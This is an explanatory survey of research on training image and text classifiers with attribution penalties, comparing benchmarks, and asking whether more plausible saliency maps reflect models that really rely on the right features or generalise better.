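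This test measures how much information the pixels carry, not whether the original model used it. Shah and colleagues therefore made images that contain a digit and an uninformative patch, one above the other in random order. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both, while those of adversarially trained networks mostly highlighted the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted it correctly too. This suggests that, when the order was random, the gradient for one image also marked places where the digit appears in other images.

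An ordinary network's gradient on the uninformative patch may still accurately measure its local sensitivity. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) helps explain this. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, called the data manifold. Suppose the wolf program also receives a third measurement that is zero in every photograph. The weight on this measurement doesn't affect the training loss, so it might be 7 by chance. The gradient below the ceiling is then (2, 0.5, 7), and the third measurement ranks first. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of changing that measurement, but no real photograph contains such a change.

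Training for robustness reduces sensitivity to such off-manifold changes, so the gradient mostly describes how the output varies among realistic images. Srinivas and colleagues found that models with more off-manifold robustness had gradients closer to those of generative models, which learn what realistic images look like. But beyond a certain point, more robustness also makes the model insensitive to meaningful differences between images, which lowers its accuracy and makes its gradients less like those of generative models.

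The gradients of adversarially trained models can therefore better show which features matter in real data. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues reported in 2024 that adversarial training also makes attributions more stable on small datasets, but not on larger ones.

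## Whether better-looking attributions reflect a changed model

An attribution penalty trains a model to produce a certain kind of attribution map. The map can change because the model relies on different features, which is the aim, but it can also change in other ways, some of which leave every prediction the same.

### Different maps from identical predictions

A classifier's softmax function turns raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂))), so only the difference between the logits matters. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adds the gradient of g to the gradient of every logit.

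Take a classifier that separates wolves from huskies by snow alone, and add g = 3m − 4s to both of its logits, where s is snow and m is muzzle length:

| | Original model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf logit | 4s | 3m |
| Husky logit | 0 | 3m − 4s |
| Wolf logit minus husky logit | 4s | 4s |
| Gradient of the wolf logit (snow, muzzle) | (4, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Gradient of the difference (snow, muzzle) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |

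The two models agree on every photograph, but a squared penalty on the gradient of the wolf logit with respect to snow is 16 for the first model and 0 for the second. In the second model's attribution map, only the muzzle appears to matter.

Gradients of log probabilities don't have this problem. For the wolf class, the gradient of log p is (1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference, so g cancels out. It also cancels with more classes, because the gradient of log pᵢ is the gradient of zᵢ minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. The original right-for-the-right-reasons penalty uses log probabilities, so this shift cannot reduce it. A penalty on the gradients of both logits would also work, since the difference cannot depend on snow if neither logit does. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) compares logit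 gradients with gradients of the probabilities themselves, which the shift also doesn't change.

The shift can also distort deletion tests that record the change in a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead.

Even the gradient of the loss can change a lot while the loss barely changes. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple such as 0.001 · sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 10. A network needs large weights to produce such a ripple, so smoothness penalties make it less likely.

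In one experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret used gradients from several networks to choose which pixels an ordinary ResNet-18 could do without, then deleted them and measured the ResNet's accuracy. Accuracy was higher when the gradients came from a network trained with an input-gradient penalty than when they came from the ResNet itself. A map from one model can therefore do well on a deletion test of another, perhaps because it finds pixels that most models can ignore.

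Researchers have also trained models to produce misleading attributions while predicting almost as accurately as before. Attributions can fail to reveal a shortcut even when nobody has tried to hide it. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models with the same architecture to answer questions about grids of shapes, such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. One model's training images also had red squares in other places, so it had to use position. In the other model's images, every red square was to the left of the circle, so counting red squares was enough. Widely used explanation methods could not distinguish the two kinds of model.

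### Better-placed attributions on X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected that training a network to use the right parts of an image would improve both its attributions and its predictions on new data. They first tested this on 500 artificial images containing one or two crosses, with a marker in a bottom corner that indicated the correct answer. An ordinary network relied on the marker, so it got the test images wrong, where the marker was in the opposite corner. Adding penalties during training moved the attributions away from the marker, and the networks generalised better.

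The results on chest X-rays were less clear. The first task was to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one of two hospital datasets, and in testing, 90% came from the other. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing, and the overlap between the top-ranked pixels of the input gradient and the mask of relevant pixels.

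| Training | Heart: accuracy | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: accuracy | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

"Masked images only" means the network trained on images whose irrelevant pixels were shuffled, then classified complete images. The activation-difference method penalises the distance between the network's internal activations for the complete and the shuffled image. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits with respect to pixels outside the mask.

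On pneumonia, GradMask's attributions overlapped most with the mask, but it classified no better than chance. The activation-difference method had the best accuracy, with slightly less overlap than ordinary training. Networks trained only on masked images improved on both tasks even though their attributions got slightly worse. These networks could not learn a shortcut from outside the mask, but a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so filters learned inside the mask also responded to similar patterns outside it.

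When neither hospital nor viewing direction predicted the disease, the methods rarely helped and sometimes made performance much worse. The activation-difference method reduced the score for enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.63.

The experiment does not show that placement is irrelevant. For the heart task, the mask was a circle that excluded only the edges of the image. A different scanner or viewing direction also changes how the lungs and heart look, so part of the shortcut was inside the mask, where no penalty applied. The right-for-the-right-reasons penalty may also have performed poorly because of its settings. Viviano and colleagues searched for λ between 0.0001 and 10, whereas Ross and colleagues usually used 1000. The two scales are not directly comparable, however.

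### Four ways to use the same annotation

Annotations of the relevant regions can be used for more than a target for the attribution map. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined four objectives for models that answer questions about images. The model receives each image as a set of boxes around detected objects, and the annotation marks which boxes matter for the question.

- **Sufficiency** trains the model to give the right answer from the important boxes alone. The loss is the cross-entropy between f(xₑ) and the label y, where xₑ is the image with the other boxes blanked out.
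- **Uncertainty** trains the model to be unsure when it sees only the unimportant boxes. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution over the answers and the model's prediction.
- **Invariance** penalises attribution on unimportant boxes. The loss is the sum of the absolute attributions there, after scaling the whole map to a fixed length.
- **Alignment** rewards a map that points in the same direction as the annotation, as measured by cosine similarity.

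Sufficiency and uncertainty depend on the model's predictions for altered images, so a model can improve on them only by changing those predictions. Invariance and alignment depend only on the attribution map, and a model might improve on them in any of the ways described above.

Ying and colleagues tested each objective on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact annotations. The shifted test set had a different mix of question types from the training set. They measured plausibility as the rank correlation between the model's attributions and the annotation, multiplied by 100.

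| Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under shift (%) | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 36.8 | 28.8 |
| Sufficiency | 71.9 | 40.9 | 16.3 |
| Uncertainty | 71.3 | 38.3 | 8.6 |
| Invariance | 71.4 | 38.9 | 28.6 |
| Alignment | 72.0 | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| All four | 72.8 | 43.8 | 22.7 |

Every objective improved accuracy under distribution shift, but only alignment made the attributions more plausible. The full method was the most accurate, but its attributions were less plausible than those of an ordinary model.

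Earlier work had found that annotation methods for this task improved accuracy just as much when the annotations were random. Ying and colleagues therefore repeated their training with random annotations, and accuracy under shift fell to 33.3%, so their gains depended on the content of the annotations. However, some of the benefit of sufficiency remained without the right annotations. Blanking out random boxes gave more than half the gain of blanking out the right ones, raising accuracy under shift to 39.1%. The gains were also much smaller for LXMERT, a stronger model already trained on other images and text, where all four objectives together raised accuracy under shift from 73.8% to 74.8%.

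Across the models trained on CLEVR-XAI, average plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy (correlation 0.14). Ying and colleagues then sorted 4 million individual predictions by how well their attributions did on deletion tests. Among the most faithful attributions, predictions with the most plausible maps were right about 90% of the time, and those with the least plausible maps about 12.5% of the time. Among the least faithful, accuracy did not vary with plausibility. This fits the idea that a plausible map is a good sign only when it is also faithful. But the comparison is observational, and easy questions may produce both good maps and correct answers.

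They also tested whether behavioural measures, such as accuracy on the important boxes alone, could predict which models would be most accurate under the shift. Ordinary test accuracy correlated at 0.86 with accuracy under shift. The best behavioural measure reached only 0.33, and combining all of them with ordinary accuracy gave 0.85, which was no improvement.

### Text classifiers and hidden computation

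For text, annotators highlight the words that justify a label, and the penalty compares these highlights with the model's attributions. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared 18 such penalties in *ER-Test*, pairing each of three ways to compute attributions with each of six measures of disagreement. They trained classifiers on short film reviews and tested them on other kinds of review. They also trained classifiers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and again tested them on other kinds of data.

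None of the penalties significantly improved accuracy on the kind of text used in training, but many did on new kinds. A penalty on the last layer's attention weights raised accuracy on long film reviews from 89.8% to 96.2%, and a penalty on input times gradient raised the F1 score on a new set of sentence pairs from 46.2% to 55.3%. Penalties on attributions from a separately trained extractor often worsened results.

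Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which people edit a text just enough to change its correct label. A model passes only if it classifies the original and all the edited versions correctly. The best penalties raised the share of passes on film reviews from 73.9% to about 81%. Highlights from a general list of emotional words cost much less to produce than highlights made for each review, and often worked about as well. On artificial sentences that test language skills such as handling negation, results depended heavily on the type of attribution.

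These tests measure predictions, not which words the models rely on. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained the same type of model on the same short reviews and examined its attributions with several methods, most of which were not used in training. They compared the usual weighted penalty with training that forces the penalty close to its minimum.

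The table shows plausibility as the probability, in percent, that a highlighted word outranks an unhighlighted one. ALTI and DecompX, like rollout, trace information through the whole model, but training used neither. The last column is the F1 score on long film reviews.

| Training | Last-layer attention | Rollout | ALTI | DecompX | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 91.0 |
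| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 93.1 |
| Same, forced low | 87.6 | 28.2 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 90.6 |
| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 92.7 |
| Same, forced low | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 89.6 |

Penalising last-layer attention more than doubled its plausibility but barely changed most of the other attributions. By the last layer, the model has already mixed information from different words, so it can change its attention there and still use the same words as before. A penalty on rollout is harder to satisfy this way because rollout covers every layer. The weighted rollout penalty had almost no effect on attributions. When Ferreira and colleagues forced its value low, the attributions from all the methods shifted towards the highlighted words, but the F1 score fell on every dataset, including the original short reviews.

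The models that relied most on the highlighted words did not generalise best. The ordinary penalty also helped less in this larger experiment. Ferreira and colleagues trained each model 15 times and found a gain of 2.1 points on long reviews, much of it from having fewer bad runs. Joshi and colleagues had trained each model three times and found a gain of 6.3 points.

### A benchmark with three kinds of shortcut

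In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured accuracy under shift, reliance on the shortcut, plausibility and faithfulness on the same models. They cut items of clothing out of the small greyscale pictures in Fashion-MNIST, resized and rotated them, and pasted them at random positions on photographs from CIFAR-10. The task is to name the item, and its exact outline serves as the mask.

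They added one of three shortcuts to the 20,000 training images:

- a coloured square in the top left corner
- a background from a particular CIFAR-10 class, such as ships behind every shirt
- a colour cast over the whole image

In three versions of the training data, the shortcut matched the correct label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the images. A fourth version had no shortcut. One test set had the same correlation as the training data, and another had shortcuts assigned at random, so they matched the label only 10% of the time.

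Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned the transformer ViT-B with each of the four VisFIS objectives and with all four together. They tried five values of λ from 0.05 to 1 and kept the one with the best accuracy on the randomised test set. The invariance and alignment objectives used plain gradients.

**Accuracy under shift.** Sufficiency, which here means training on the clothing against a plain background, raised accuracy on the randomised test set by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The objectives that act on attributions raised it by at most 1.6 points. Gains were largest for strong shortcuts and close to zero when there was no shortcut. Sufficiency worked best for coloured squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, which the plain background removes. It helped less with the colour cast, which also tints the clothing. Accuracy often fell slightly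 on the test set that still contained the shortcut, as expected if a model has stopped using a helpful cue.

To see which cue a model relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues showed it the clothing alone and then the shortcut alone. A model that names 70% of items from the clothing and 40% from the shortcut scores 30 points in favour of the clothing. Ordinary ResNets relied mainly on the coloured square at every correlation strength, but on backgrounds and colour casts only when the correlation was high. Sufficiency shifted models towards the clothing most consistently, while invariance and alignment had smaller and less regular effects.

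The plausibility score was the share of total attribution that fell inside the clothing's outline. Invariance and alignment raised it by up to 14 percentage points on average, far more consistently than sufficiency did. The improvement was clearest for plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients. It was weaker for LIME, SHAP, and occlusion, which hides one region at a time. As with the text classifiers, the attributions most similar to the one penalised in training changed most.

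**Faithfulness.** The faithfulness test deletes pixels in steps, once from the highest-ranked down and once from the lowest-ranked up. After each step i of n, the program records whether the prediction is still the same, writing Mᵢ for the first order and Lᵢ for the second (1 if it is the same, 0 if not). The score is

Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³.

If a ranking is good, deleting the highest-ranked features first changes the prediction quickly, while deleting the lowest-ranked first changes it slowly. With 20 steps, the first step has a weight of 1 and the tenth a weight of 0.17, so most of the score depends on the first few deletions.

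Invariance and alignment improved the faithfulness score for some gradient-based attributions, but not reliably. Sufficiency often lowered it on ResNet-18. When backgrounds matched the label 95% of the time, sufficiency increased both accuracy under shift and reliance on the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six attribution methods. The transformer's scores started lower and improved more often.

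### How the four results fit together

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training can move the explanation towards the object more than it moves the model. This can make the explanation more plausible but less faithful, without changing accuracy under distribution shift. For example, suppose a network adds up evidence from the coloured square and the clothing, and chooses a class if its total exceeds 1.8, the score of the strongest rival class.

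| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the square | 3 | 2 |
| Evidence from the clothing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Attribution on the clothing | 25% | 70% |
| Total after deleting the top-ranked region | 1 | 2 |

The map now looks much better, but the network's accuracy under shift has not improved. Although the network relies on the clothing a little more than before, it still predicts the square's class, by 2 to 1.5, when the two cues point to different classes. Before the penalty, the map ranked the square first, which was implausible but faithful, since deleting the square changed the prediction. The new map ranks the clothing first, which is plausible but unfaithful, since deleting the clothing does not change the prediction when the square's evidence of 2 is still above 1.8.

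In a linear model, the map could not change so much unless the weights did, because the gradients equal the weights. A deep network could have gradients near zero on the square around each training image and still respond strongly when the square changes colour. If the map is scaled to a fixed overall magnitude, steeper gradients on the clothing can also reduce the square's share, even if the network uses the square as much as before. A ripple like the one Srinivas and Fleuret describe would have this effect.

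The logit shift may also have contributed to the plausibility gains. Dembinsky and colleagues computed their gradient, occlusion, LIME and SHAP maps from the logit of the predicted class, so adding the same function of the input to every logit would change these maps but not the predictions recorded in the faithfulness test. The faithfulness score could still change, because the test deletes pixels in the order given by the map. Computing the maps from log probabilities instead would show how much of the plausibility gains came from such a shift.

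None of these routes can satisfy sufficiency, because it does not use the attributions. It penalises the network for wrong answers on images where the square or background is missing.

Redundancy is a likely cause of its lower faithfulness scores. Dembinsky and colleagues computed the scores on images that still contained the shortcut, and in the strongest setting the shortcut agreed with the clothing 95% of the time. A network that recognises both cues can use whichever is left, so deleting the top-ranked pixels has less effect even if the ranking is correct. Training on clothing against a plain background also prepares the network for the test, which fills deleted pixels with the same average colour as that background. As with the other deletion tests, a lower score may therefore mean that deletion affects the network less, not that its attributions are worse.

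### How far the benchmark generalises

The images are artificial, with one known shortcut at a time and perfect masks. Real shortcuts are usually less distinct, which would probably make sufficiency less effective, since it depends on being able to cut the shortcut out. The artificial images also suit this objective because an item of clothing is still easy to recognise on a plain background, whereas a diagnosis may depend on the tissue around a lesion.

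The training for invariance and alignment used only plain gradients. Ying and colleagues had found plain gradients slightly better than the alternatives, including expected gradients, but their model's inputs were boxes from an object detector instead of pixels. On pixels, penalising expected gradients or the gradient throughout a region might change the model more than training on plain gradients does.

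Dembinsky and colleagues chose the best of five values of λ by accuracy on the randomised test set and then reported accuracy on that same set, which makes every objective look somewhat more accurate than it would on fresh data. The gain of 1.6 points is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the values of λ they tried. Choosing λ by accuracy also probably understates how much the objectives can improve plausibility. When they chose λ for plausibility instead, the gains became more consistent, and invariance and alignment were still the best objectives for it. A developer may not have a test set with the shortcut removed, and so could not choose λ by accuracy on one.

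The combined objective used the λ values chosen for each part separately. It did not consistently match the best single objective, but tuning those values together might have improved it.

### Why robust mask penalties report much larger gains

Ghitu and colleagues report that R4, which penalises the largest masked gradient in a region, raised worst-group accuracy on Decoy MNIST from 22% to 95%. Several differences between the studies probably help explain why this gain is so much larger than the 1.6 points from another attribution penalty.

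The first difference is how they measure accuracy. Worst-group accuracy covers only the examples that the shortcut hurts most. Average accuracy on Decoy MNIST rose by 33 points, from 63.9% to 97.0%. On the skin-lesion images, the certified form of R4 raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points but average accuracy by only 3.4. The gain in average accuracy is much closer to Dembinsky and colleagues' figures. Their figures are also averaged over several settings, including some with weak shortcuts that left little to correct.

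The training data differ as well. In Decoy MNIST, the shade of the square matches the digit in every training image, so nothing in the prediction loss discourages the network from using it. When a shortcut matches the label in 95% of 20,000 images, about 1,000 images contradict it, and the prediction loss pushes even an ordinary network somewhat towards the real task. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary ResNets still relied heavily on the coloured square at 95% and lost a lot of accuracy without it, which left the attribution penalties plenty to improve.

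Ghitu and colleagues' ordinary networks were weak baselines. Their Decoy MNIST network had a single hidden layer, and they trained it without weight decay. On a version of the skin-lesion task with an added coloured patch, their ordinary network scored about 50% on two classes, no better than guessing. They did use weight decay with the older penalties in their comparison, and it seems to have provided much of the protection. Dembinsky and colleagues used the same weight decay with and without a penalty, so weight decay could not contribute to their gains.

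On Decoy MNIST, the original penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 85%, which is 63 of the 72 points gained, although some of those 63 may be due to weight decay. This penalty applies only at the training points, so R4's control of the gradient throughout a region is probably not the main source of the improvement.

The size of the penalty may matter more. The right-for-the-right-reasons penalty and R4 both act on the actual gradient of the masked features, so a model can bring the penalty to zero only by making that gradient zero. Dembinsky and colleagues' invariance penalty acts on the masked features' share of the total. They also used weaker penalties. Ross and colleagues recommend a penalty about as large as the prediction loss, but the invariance loss was often smaller, by a factor of up to 100, and λ never exceeded 1. Dembinsky and colleagues consider this range sufficient because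 small values of λ already changed the attributions and larger ones added little. That shows that the maps had stopped improving, but a stronger penalty might still have changed the predictions.

Running R4 on the Fashion-MNIST images would separate most of these causes, provided the shortcut matched every label and both kinds of accuracy were reported. The closest existing comparison is on Salient ImageNet, where Ghitu and colleagues fine-tuned an already well-trained ResNet-18. The adversarial form of R4 shifted the network's sensitivity towards relevant features but left its accuracy unchanged.
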